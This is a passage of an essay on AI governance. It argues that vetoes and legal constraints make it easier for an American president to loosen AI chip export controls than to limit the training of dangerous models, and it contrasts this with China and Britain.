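Constraints that protect a country from a reckless leader can also block a leader who is more cautious than the institutions around him. A veto preserves whatever would happen without a new decision. In a choice about war, that is usually peace, so vetoes favour caution. In AI, however, companies will keep training more powerful models unless somebody stops them, so an institution that can block new policy helps keep development going, whether or not its members intend that.

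American law makes it much easier for a president to relax export controls on AI chips than to limit the training of dangerous models. Trump needed no votes in Congress to let Nvidia sell H200s to China. A president who wanted a binding treaty to limit such training would need the votes of 67 senators and the agreement of a rival government. AI companies would probably sue a president who tried to impose a limit at home without a new law, and the Supreme Court's ruling against Trump's tariffs suggests that they could win.

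In a crisis over AI, a cautious American president could therefore have less influence than a bold one. Saunders describes the same pattern in war, but the cause would be different. A cautious president might also face accusations of weakness over AI, especially if China seemed to be ahead, but the larger obstacle would be the number of people who had to consent.

The imbalance does not apply to every decision. A president can simply refuse an export licence or keep AI out of a weapons system. The imbalance is also smaller in other countries. Xi could probably impose limits on training as easily as he could remove them, so weak constraints in China allow unusual caution as well as unusual risk. A British prime minister with a large majority could pass a strict law within months, but it would have little effect on models that companies train abroad.

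A cautious leader also cannot always reverse the effects of a bold predecessor's decisions. Trump undid Biden's reporting rule with a signature. A later president could cancel Trump's remaining export licences the same way, but could not retrieve the chips that Nvidia had already delivered.
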